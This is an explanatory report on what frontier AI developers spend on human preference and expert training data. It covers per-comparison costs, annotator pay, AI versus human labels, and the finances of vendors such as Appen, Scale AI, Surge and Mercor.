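# Spending on human preference and expert data for frontier AI

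## What are AI developers buying, and what does one piece of human data cost?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build large language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly using human data, which is material they pay people to produce for training or testing a model. Much of this data comes through vendors, which recruit annotators and experts and sell their output.

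AI developers mainly buy four products. In a written demonstration, a person writes a prompt and an ideal answer, which the model learns to imitate during supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step of post-training. A preference comparison is one judgement of which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers as people would, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers that score well. A grading rubric lists the criteria another model can use to mark an attempt at one task. An RL environment is a simulated workspace, such as a help desk with tickets and customer records, where a model learns by trial and error and an automatic grader scores the result. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, describes all four in its profile of Mercor, a San Francisco vendor.

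A computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write rubrics for judging them, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on Mercor's workers by 凤凰网 (iFeng).

### The price of a comparison

Comparisons are the cheapest of these goods and the best documented, but their price differs at each stage of the supply chain. The vendor charges more than the worker receives, and the developer's full cost also includes instructions, checking, rejected work and its own engineers' time.

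The clearest record of workers' pay comes from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 American crowdworkers tried to get chatbots to give harmful replies. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. Most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. The team put the total cost of crowdwork at $60,000 or more for 38,961 conversations, which is consistent with those rates at about $1.54 each. Most conversations had one to four turns, with one comparison per turn, so the labour for each comparison cost between about $0.39 and $1.54.

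The team estimates that engineering, model training and inference raised the total cost at least tenfold. That puts it at $600,000 or more, or at least $15 per conversation. Much of this is fixed cost, so a project ten times the size would cost less than ten times as much.

Vendors seldom publish prices, but in 2023 Google Cloud listed simple text classification at $90 to $129 per thousand 50-word units. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used that price in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* to calculate a cost of $0.67 for choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post. The figure excludes annotator training and any premium for expertise. Lambert, a researcher who has bought such data, puts a human preference at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

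*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model of that name, describes a dataset of 1,418,091 comparisons that Meta collected. This is more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets combined.

| Price per comparison | What the price covers | Cost of 1,418,091 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| $0.39 | Crowdworkers' pay in 2022, at four comparisons per conversation | $0.55 million |
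| $0.67 | Google Cloud's list price in 2023, short texts | $0.95 million |
| $1.54 | Crowdworkers' pay in 2022, at one comparison per conversation | $2.2 million |
| $10 | High vendor price, 2026 | $14.2 million |

The figures in the low rows are probably too low for Llama 2. Meta's annotators wrote the prompt themselves, chose between two answers and rated how much better the winner was, in dialogues that averaged 3.9 turns. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimated that the data cost $6–10 million by extrapolating from public contracts, which implies $4.23 to $7.05 per comparison. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) gives $8 million but cites the same newsletter, so it isn't independent evidence. The show notes of Latent Space, the podcast on which Lambert first offered the estimate, put Llama 2's total cost above $20 million and attribute it primarily to preference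 data. If "primarily" means more than half, each comparison cost over $7. Meta published the number of comparisons but not the price, so the best available guess is a few dollars each.

A comparison carries little information for its price. The reward model trains to minimise −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the chosen and the rejected answer and σ turns the difference into a probability. In this basic form, each comparison shows only which answer should score higher, and some comparisons are weak evidence even of that. On new helpfulness data, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had called one answer significantly better. Agreement was only 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

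Meta preferred comparisons to demonstrations. It stopped collecting written demonstrations at 27,540, after its researchers inspected 180 examples and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. Judging which of two answers is better is easier than writing a good one, so comparisons remain useful after demonstrations stop improving the model.

Unusable data also raises the cost of each usable item. Lambert describes a small vendor contract as about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a larger share of the early batches discarded while buyer and vendor settle the instructions. If a fraction *d* of the items is unusable, a price *p* becomes *p*/(1 − *d*), so a $5 comparison costs $7.50 when a third of the delivery fails. Lambert thinks millions of dollars have probably been spent on preference data that no final model used.

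Piece rates make the problem worse. Some of the crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues hired reused one template and changed a word or two, because they earned more by producing more. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), relays an account of a more extreme case in China, an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The developer budgeted 50 yuan an item, roughly $7. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan, a subcontractor at 12 to 15, and the student who did it received 1.5 to 3 yuan, between 3% and 6% of the buyer's price. Buyers there commonly check only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so contractors polish the first 5% and generate the rest with a script. If only that 5% is genuine, each genuine item costs the developer 1,000 yuan. This is one anonymous order, and nothing suggests that American contracts look like it, but it shows how much pay, price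 and full cost can differ.

Checking that people do the work themselves also costs money, but a developer that fails to catch AI use pays human rates for AI-generated labels. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI tools on tasks meant to train the company's models.

### What the workers earn

The lowest well-known rate is for moderation work. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) repeats earlier coverage that Kenyan workers received under $2 an hour for labelling text to make ChatGPT less toxic. Anthropic's crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk received at least $15 to $19 an hour in 2022. Since then, developers have turned to more educated annotators. Judging legal or medical answers takes a lawyer or a doctor, whereas annotating simple chat took only general literacy.

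Advertised rates for such people in late 2026 are far higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs updates regularly, gives medians rather than standout listings. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The median advertised rate in medicine and nursing ranged from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI, and in law from $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO. For mathematics and science roles open to US residents, the ones best suited to someone with a PhD, the median across platforms was $90. That is a little below the "$100/hour or more" given in Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts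 to train LLMs* (2026).

The widest gap is in the board's combined category of law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24 for roles open to US residents. A 12.5-fold difference within one category must reflect very different work, so any single "expert rate" is a poor basis for estimating what a developer spends.

Average pay is lower. Mercor paid its experts an average of $85 an hour in October 2025, with some specialists earning up to $200, according to Contrary Research. By August 2026 the company said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. That is about $133 per person per day, or just over an hour and a half of work at the earlier average rate, so hourly rates are a poor guide to contractors' income. EconoTimes'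 *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

Workers can also lose hours when a project is paused or cancelled. 凤凰网 reports on a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who answered an advertisement for copywriting starting at $45 an hour and joined a Mercor project. The project was paused two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. Her income stopped even though her hourly rate had not changed.

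Katya's project also gives a rough idea of what more expensive data costs. Several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers, and then exhaustive criteria for those answers, and each task took a few hours. At Mercor's average of $85 an hour, a three-hour task costs $255 in pay, or about $344 after the 35% markup that Contrary Research reports for early 2024. One demonstration with its rubric therefore costs about as much as 34 comparisons at $10 each, or 344 at $1. Chinese prices fall in a similar range. 虎嗅网 reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a real user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan for a complex piece of work across several tools.

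### AI labels against human labels

AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The result depends on how closely the two probabilities agree and how training responds to the difference.

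In 2023, Lee and colleagues put the cost of an AI preference label at $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one. The AI figure was based on GPT-4's rates. For each label, the AI judge read about 830 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and text and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, then repeated the process with the answers in reverse order, because models tend to favour an answer in a particular position. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model with supervised fine-tuning alone 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. When raters compared the two feedback models directly, they preferred each equally often. Results were similar for helpful dialogue, but AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% harmless replies compared with 76% for human feedback.

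The judge's quality mattered, however. When the two responses switched places, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 still chose whichever was in the same position in 18% of pairs, while the smallest did so in 56%. Reward models trained on the smallest version's labels predicted human choices 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for those trained on the largest version's labels and 79.3% for those trained on human labels.

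That experiment gave each method similar amounts of data, whereas a buyer with a fixed budget has to choose which kind of data to spend it on. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues tested that choice in *Human or Synthetic?* (November 2026), using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and two tasks, helpful conversation and summarisation. They spent $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 on either human or synthetic comparisons, and added a $13,000 tier for human data, enough for 10,000 examples. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test cases, and the win rate is how often it preferred the trained model's answer.

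For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model played random personas, wrote the conversations or posts and produced two candidate answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then voted 32 times on each pair, in shuffled order, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer. Each pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, nearly all of it for the voting. One vote on a pair of summaries cost about $0.0006, almost fifty times less than one pass of the GPT-4 judge at 2023 prices.

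The team assumed that human data cost $1.30 an example, based on Ganguli and colleagues' $60,000. This estimate covers only labour and carries over the confusion between conversations and comparisons. Varying it between $1.00 and $1.60 did not change the outcome. Human data would still be too expensive for small budgets under a wider range of prices, since the 10,000 examples would cost $3,900 at $0.39 each and $100,000 at Lambert's $10.

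$1,000 buys 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Synthetic data delivered most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. Human data from HelpSteer3, which Nvidia commissioned under explicit guidelines, barely changed the models' performance at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. In summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama reached a win rate of 0.72 on synthetic data and 0.59 on $13,000 of human data. Qwen's win rate fell from 0.41 untrained to 0.20 after $300 of human comparisons, and it needed about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to recover.

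The summarisation result is open to some doubt. The judge was told to ignore whether a summary captured the poster's voice or read like human writing, so it may have scored the human data lower than people would have. The check against human judgement was also small. Two of the paper's authors labelled 50 cases per task, and on summaries they agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

AI labels are the better buy at small budgets but the worse one when the buyer already has plenty. Olmo got worse when the last few hundred dollars of spending brought the budget to the $1,000 tier. Its helpfulness win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794, and the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

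According to a rule of thumb in Lambert's book, human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias, which helps explain the pattern. Suppose each label misses the truth by a systematic bias *b* plus random noise of variance *s*². The average of *n* labels then has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. A budget *B* at price *c* buys *B*/*c* labels, so the error is *b*² + *s*²*c*/*B*. Spending more reduces the error from noise but not the error from bias. Cheap labels therefore give a lower error when the budget is small and noise causes most of the error, and more expensive, less biased labels give a lower error when the budget is large. Training a model is more complicated than taking an average, but the helpfulness curves have this shape. If they hold for larger models and better judges, which Banerjee and colleagues did not test, a developer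 that can afford a million comparisons is well into the range where less biased labels give a lower error.

Cheap human preference data can also make models less helpful. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers its comparisons from Reddit scores, so it needs no paid annotators, but it made all three models less helpful than they were before training on it. Filtering the data by topic and by score did not fix the problem. Reddit scores reflect humor and visibility as well as usefulness.

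Splitting a fixed $13,000 budget, with 95% to 99% going to human data, also generally did worse than spending it all on the better source, human or synthetic. Because synthetic pairs are so cheap, even the 95% split contained nearly seven of them for every human one. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) had already reported that a seven-to-one mixture could degrade a reward model, although a roughly equal one worked. Lambert describes a more selective arrangement, in which people label the hard cases, where a model is most likely to be wrong, and the model labels the rest. Banerjee and colleagues leave targeted human data of this kind to future work.

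## Why did the money move from crowdwork firms to Scale AI and Surge AI, and what did Meta's investment change?

Crowdwork firms split large jobs into thousands of small tasks and pay online workers a little for each one. Appen, a Sydney company, was among the best known in 2021. It is listed on the Australian stock exchange, so it has to publish its accounts. Scale AI and Surge AI, the San Francisco vendors that overtook it, do not, so their rise is harder to measure than Appen's decline. Appen reports in US dollars, but its shares trade in Australian dollars (A$).

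### Appen and the end of bulk labelling

Appen's revenue fell by 13% in 2022 and by almost 30% in 2023, to $273 million, according to The MilSource's *Alphabet ends its Appen partnership* (2024). Those percentages imply revenue of about $450 million in 2021 and $390 million in 2022. In January 2024, Google told Appen that it would end all their projects by 19 March. Work for Google had brought in $82.8 million in 2023, or 30% of Appen's revenue, at a gross margin of 26%, according to Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024). That margin left Appen about $21.5 million after the direct costs of the work.

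Appen's shares fell by as much as 41%, to 27 Australian cents, after Google terminated its contract. They had once traded at A$42, which valued the company at A$5 billion, according to Business News Australia's *Appen shares slump 41 per cent after Google terminates $83m contract* (2024). By mid-2026 the market value was A$380 million, about a thirteenth of the peak, based on figures in Simply Wall St's *Appen Past Earnings Performance*.

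Losing Google hurt Appen badly, but revenue had already dropped by about $175 million in two years while Google was still a customer. Revenue from other customers then grew from about $190 million in 2023 to $220.9 million in 2024, a rise of 16% according to Capital Brief's *Appen trims full-year loss as AI projects boost revenue*. Including what Google paid before it left, total revenue was $234.3 million in 2024. It was $230.8 million in 2025. Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) presents the 2025 figure as growth of 4.5%, which is correct only if the 2024 figure excludes Google. With Google included, revenue fell by 1.5%.

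Appen's losses have shrunk more than its revenue. Capital Brief's figures imply that its net loss fell from about $118 million in 2023 to $20 million in 2024. Appen's stock exchange filing reports a loss of $21.8 million for 2025.

China now accounts for all of Appen's growth. Revenue there rose 75% in 2025, to $102.9 million, while revenue in the rest of the company, Appen Global, fell 21%, to $127.9 million. For the first half of 2026, Appen's *Directors' report* (2026) gives revenue of $76.2 million for China, up 80%, and $43.7 million for Appen Global, down 27%. At that pace, Appen Global's revenue for the whole of 2026 would be less than $90 million.

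Appen blamed "challenging external operating and macro conditions" for the earlier falls. When Google left, the journalist Jessica Sier gave a more specific explanation, that ChatGPT had allowed technology companies to automate the collection and management of their own data. Buyers' needs had changed too. Albergotti (2025) recounts in *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* that Scale AI also began by hiring low-wage workers around the world to categorise data, but that OpenAI wanted people to grade language models' answers. Almost anyone can mark whether a photograph contains a car, and a model can now do it for far less, so spending shifted to the skilled judgement that developers still needed from people.

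Appen's results in China suggest that the type of work mattered more than the type of firm. The company credits its growth there to new and expanding projects for large language models, so an old crowdwork firm could sell this newer kind of work. It had less success outside China. Appen said its global business finished 2025 strongly after winning generative AI projects, but that business shrank again in the next half-year.

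Anthropic recruited most of its crowdworkers in 2022 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Amazon closed the service permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon gave no reason in the notice, but workers' use of AI was a basic problem for the service. Swiss researchers found in 2023 that up to 46% of its workers were using AI models to complete their tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*.

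### Scale AI before the Meta deal

Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale in 2016. During the pandemic he lived with Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, and saw early that language models would need a different kind of data. Albergotti writes that by 2025 Scale was paying university professors, coders and comedians as well as ordinary labellers. Investors' valuation of the company quadrupled in four years.

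| Date | Transaction | Valuation of Scale |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Sale of $325 million in new shares | $7.3 billion |
| May 2024 | Funding round | $13.8 billion |
| First half of 2025 | Planned sale of about $150 million in existing shares | About $25 billion |
| June 2025 | Meta's purchase of 49% for $14.3 billion | About $29 billion |

Revenue grew quickly too, but more slowly than Scale had told investors to expect. Scale had told prospective investors that revenue would pass $1 billion in 2024, but it took in about $870 million and also missed its profit target, according to documents described in The Information's *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale* (2025). In May 2024 Wang had told Fortune (2024) that annual recurring revenue had tripled in 2023 and would reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024. That forecast isn't directly comparable with the $870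 million, because recurring revenue is a yearly rate measured at one moment, and a fast-growing company can reach a rate of $1.4 billion in December but take in much less over the year.

Figures for earlier years are less reliable. The research firm Sacra puts Scale's 2023 revenue at $760 million, but Scale told Forbes that it had brought in $2.5 billion over its entire history (*Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). Revenue in 2024 and 2025 accounts for nearly $1.9 billion of that, which leaves about $650 million for all the years from 2016 to 2023. Sacra's estimate for 2023 alone is higher than that, so it is probably wrong.

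Scale forecast revenue of $2 billion for 2025, more than double its 2024 revenue, according to Fortune (2025). That growth helps explain the $25 billion valuation, which was 29 times Scale's 2024 revenue but only 12.5 times its forecast for 2025.

### What Meta's $14.3 billion bought

Meta announced its deal with Scale on 12 June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake, which implies a valuation of $29.2 billion. Wang left to lead Meta's effort to build "superintelligence", an AI far more capable than people, and took about ten colleagues with him. Scale had roughly 1,500 employees, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), so Meta didn't take over the workforce that ran the data business.

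Most of the $14.3 billion paid for shares rather than annotation, so it should not be added to Meta's data spending. The Information's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* (2025), which appeared before the deal closed, reports that the cash would go to Scale's existing shareholders. Meta's accounts record $13.79 billion of the total as an equity investment, which leaves only about $0.5 billion of the announced price for anything else.

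Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, close to the value of the shares alone. At the $25 billion valuation under negotiation that spring, the stake would have cost $12.25 billion. Meta paid about $2 billion more, perhaps to secure Wang's move or a closer commercial relationship, or to persuade the shareholders to sell. The total is almost six times all the revenue that Scale reported for its first ten years.

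Albergotti reported the opposite two days before the announcement. Two people familiar with the talks told him that a big part of the investment required Scale to do future work for Meta, and he described the money as partly an advance payment for data. His account is hard to reconcile with the payment to shareholders. He also reported that Wang would stay on as Scale's chief executive, so some of the terms may have changed later or been relayed to him inaccurately.

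His sources may have been describing a separate promise to buy data. Forbes estimates that Meta's yearly purchase commitment to Scale through 2030 equals nearly half of Scale's sales, according to Simplify's *Scale AI*, a company profile on a jobs site. On 2025 revenue, that would be a little under $500 million a year. At that rate, Meta would need almost 29 years to spend $14.3 billion. The estimate is second-hand, and some of the purchases could be for things other than human data, but this commitment is the only part of the arrangement that belongs in an estimate of Meta's data spending.

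### Customers and revenue after the deal

The deal made Scale's other customers uneasy because their orders showed Scale which skills they wanted to improve, and their instructions and sample answers showed how. After June 2025, Meta, which competes with Google and OpenAI, owned almost half of the company that received this information. Meta's shares carried no votes, but Scale's founder now worked for Meta.

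Scale's rivals quickly saw a chance to win its clients. Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of Turing, which sells data to several large developers, told Albergotti that some clients might "prefer to work with a more neutral provider". Ticong reports in *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab* that Mercor's chief executive described a spike in demand from clients leaving Scale, and that Invisible Technologies advertised its independence. All three companies stood to gain from these claims, and none gave a figure.

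It is harder to establish which customers left. CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Scale's website did not list OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers, and that none of the three answered CNBC's questions. Dennis Cinelli, Scale's finance chief at the time, said "we're still in business with all our customers", and Scale denied that OpenAI's spending had changed. Cinelli's statement could be true even if the business had shrunk, since a developer can keep a contract open but order much less.

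More recent evidence is also mixed. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) names the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of War as customers. Of these, only Meta develops frontier models. But *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scale's frontier data team as working for OpenAI and Google. Some large customers probably cut their orders, but probably not all of them left for good.

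Forbes reports that Scale's 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion. That was about 15% more than in 2024 but only half the forecast. Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) calls 2025 the company's biggest year of revenue, driven by over $1 billion in "new business". New business usually means signed contracts, which may bring in revenue over several years, so the two figures don't conflict. Meta's investment doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because Scale had already missed its 2024 target and more than five months of 2025 had passed before the deal.

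The total also doesn't show the change in what Scale sells. Jason Droege, who took over from Wang, shifted investment from data labelling towards AI applications for companies and governments. According to Simplify, Scale says that its revenue from applications more than doubled in the second half of 2025. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Droege described each of the main revenue streams as a "multi-hundred-million dollar business".

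Those statements imply a rough upper limit on Scale's data revenue. If applications brought in at least $200 million in 2025, data brought in no more than about $800 million. Total revenue grew by less than $130 million, so if applications grew by more than that, data sales fell. If Meta's purchases were entirely for data and ran at nearly $500 million a year, all other data customers combined would have paid Scale about $300 million. Scale has not confirmed these assumptions, but they suggest how a vendor could lose much of its business with other developers while its total revenue rose.

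The shift continued in 2026. In May the Pentagon awarded Scale a $500 million contract, five times the size of its 2025 deal, to help sift through data and support decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Simplify describes the sum as a cap on spending, so Scale may receive less. In July Scale appointed Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. Its applications business was then on track to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Dina's *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026).

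In early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in the business and reorganising it around what customers now needed. Estrada writes that the $29 billion implied by Meta's purchase is still Scale's latest confirmed valuation, so no share sale has shown what investors think the company is worth after these changes.

### Surge AI was already ahead

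Edwin Chen, a former engineer at Google and Meta, founded Surge AI in 2020 and funded its growth from revenue, whereas Scale raised outside money. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Surge was profitable and had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024. Another published figure is $1.2 billion. Surge's 2024 revenue was therefore at least 15% higher than Scale's, and 38% higher if the larger figure is right. Neither figure comes from published accounts, and it's unclear whether they measure the same thing.

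Surge was already ahead of Scale the year before Meta's investment, so the deal can't have caused its lead. That year, Scale was missing its targets while Surge, with no outside funding, sold more of a similar product. Meta's investment gave developers another reason to look for other suppliers, but many of them were already buying from Surge. Surge also recruits at the expensive end of the market, as its advertised rates for law, medicine and finance show.

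Within weeks of Meta's deal, Surge was in talks to raise up to $1 billion, its first outside capital, at a valuation of $15 billion or more. That valuation was a target in mid-2025, and it remains unclear whether the round closed. At 12.5 to 15 times Surge's 2024 revenue, $15 billion was modest compared with Meta's deal, which had just bought a stake in Scale at 33 times revenue. At that multiple, Surge would have been worth at least $33 billion.

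## How large is the market now, and how fast is it growing?

Surge AI took in at least $1 billion in 2024, when Mercor was still a minor vendor. By June 2026, Mercor was billing customers at a rate of $2 billion a year. Any estimate of the market's size depends on what each vendor's figures count. Mercor is the most useful example because its leaked financial documents can be compared with its public statements.

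### Run rate and revenue

Mercor, which started in 2023 as a hiring service, announces most of its sales figures as run rates, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, a TechCrunch report from September 2025, explains the figures this way and gives rates of $75 million for February 2025 and $100 million for March. The rate passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to a post by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, cited in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Sacra's company profile, *Mercor*, estimates $3 billion for the end of October.

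| Date | Run rate | Valuation | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $75 million | $2 billion | 27 |
| September–October 2025 | $450 million | $10 billion | 22 |
| June–July 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion (in talks) | 10 |
| October–November 2026 | $3 billion (Sacra's estimate) | $20 billion | 7 |

The run rate grew almost 27-fold between February 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. The valuation grew more slowly, so investors paid less for each dollar of sales as the company got bigger. Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) confirmed Mercor's $20 billion valuation on 10 November 2026 and announced a $750 million funding round. Some of that money bought shares from employees, but Mercor has not said how much, so the amount of new capital is unknown.

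Mercor booked $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to documents seen by The Information, which averages to $102 million a month. Its $2 billion run rate is June's revenue multiplied by 12, which implies about $167 million that month.

Growth explains most of the gap, though perhaps not all. Sacra puts the run rate at $760 million at the end of 2025, or $63 million a month. If monthly revenue had grown from there to $167 million at a constant percentage rate, the half-year would have totaled about $694 million. The booked figure is 12% lower, so either sales rose mostly towards the end of the half-year or one of the two run rates is a little too high.

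Mercor's payments to its contractors suggest that the $2 billion annual rate was real. Mercor paid them over $4 million a day in August, a rate of about $1.5 billion a year. Contractors receive about two thirds of what customers pay, so customers were spending roughly $2.2 billion a year.

The rate is less certain to last. In *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, Lazarus (2026) calls the $2 billion "annual recurring revenue", a term software companies use for subscriptions. But Mercor sells projects, which customers can pause or cancel at short notice.

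### What the 70% growth measures

The Information reports that the $614 million is 70% more than Mercor's revenue for all of 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, describes the 70% as year-on-year growth, which would mean the comparison is with only the first half of 2025.

Mercor's 70% rise to $614 million must be measured against its revenue for the whole of 2025, which is also how Sacra describes the comparison. The rise implies earlier revenue of $361 million. To take in that much in the first half of 2025, Mercor would have needed an average of $60 million a month, but in September its run rate was still $450 million a year, or $37.5 million a month.

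Interpolating between the published run rates gives Mercor revenue of roughly $60 million for the first half of 2025, which means its revenue grew about tenfold year on year. The documents also imply that its revenue for the year to June 2026 was at most $975 million, less than half the June run rate. That maximum assumes all of the $361 million arrived in the second half of 2025.

### What Mercor keeps

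Gross revenue includes the money that Mercor passes on to contractors. They received about two thirds of the $614 million, or around $410 million, which left the company a little over $200 million for its own costs and profit. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, reportedly rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030.

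At a 27% margin, a customer pays $137 for work that costs the vendor $100. At 33% the price is $149, and at 56% it would be $227. Part of the rise in margins could come from selling the same ready-made dataset to several customers, which costs little after the first sale. Otherwise, a growing share of spending on human data would go to vendors rather than to the people who produce the data.

Gross profit matters more than gross revenue for valuing Mercor. Its $20 billion valuation was about 10 times annualized June sales but, at a 33% margin, about 30 times the gross profit on those sales. Gross revenue is still the right measure of what AI developers spend, because it includes everything the customer pays.

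### Dependence on a few buyers

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $559 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it also sells to younger developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

In March 2026 hackers reached Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to AI models, and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta, which had also been a customer, paused all its work with Mercor and had not resumed by July. Five contractors sued over the alleged exposure of their personal data.

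Sales still grew quickly. Foody said in early July that the run rate had doubled from $1 billion in four months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, and OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. That same week, Mercor told investors it already had at least one funding offer at a $20 billion valuation, Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Other buyers more than made up for the loss of Meta's business, but Mercor has so few large customers that it might not recover as easily from losing two at once.

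### Handshake, Turing, Invisible and Snorkel

Handshake has grown faster than Mercor. It ran a job site for college graduates for about a decade before it began selling AI training work in 2025. The Information reports that this business reached a gross run rate of nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January and $5–10 million a year earlier. The figure excludes the job site, so it is a cleaner measure of spending on human data than most vendors' totals. According to 虎嗅网, Handshake also has about 800 experts on full-time contracts, whereas most vendors pay by the hour or the task.

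| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake AI | Nearly $1 billion run rate in 2026 | About $3.5 billion for the whole company in 2022 |
| Turing | $300 million in 2024 | $2.2 billion in March 2025 |
| Invisible Technologies | $134 million in 2024 | Over $2 billion in September 2025 |
| Snorkel AI | No published accounts | $1.3 billion in May 2025 |

These rows are not directly comparable. Handshake's valuation predates its AI business, and the revenue figures for Turing and Invisible are almost two years old. Both companies also do other work. Turing began by placing software engineers with companies, and Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes its model-training work as an extension of that business. Invisible runs back-office processes for corporate customers. Snorkel started with software that labels data automatically and later added datasets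 written by experts.

### Chinese developers as customers

The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the number and said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

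Little of the money seems to go to Mercor. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Foody has confirmed the company has Chinese customers but says they bring in less than 1% of revenue. Even at Sacra's $3 billion run rate, that is under $30 million a year. If these figures are right, other vendors receive at least 94% of the $500 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk has linked eight other companies, including Surge, Turing and Invisible, to work for Chinese developers, although the strength of its evidence varied. Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and seek Chinese model developers as clients, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

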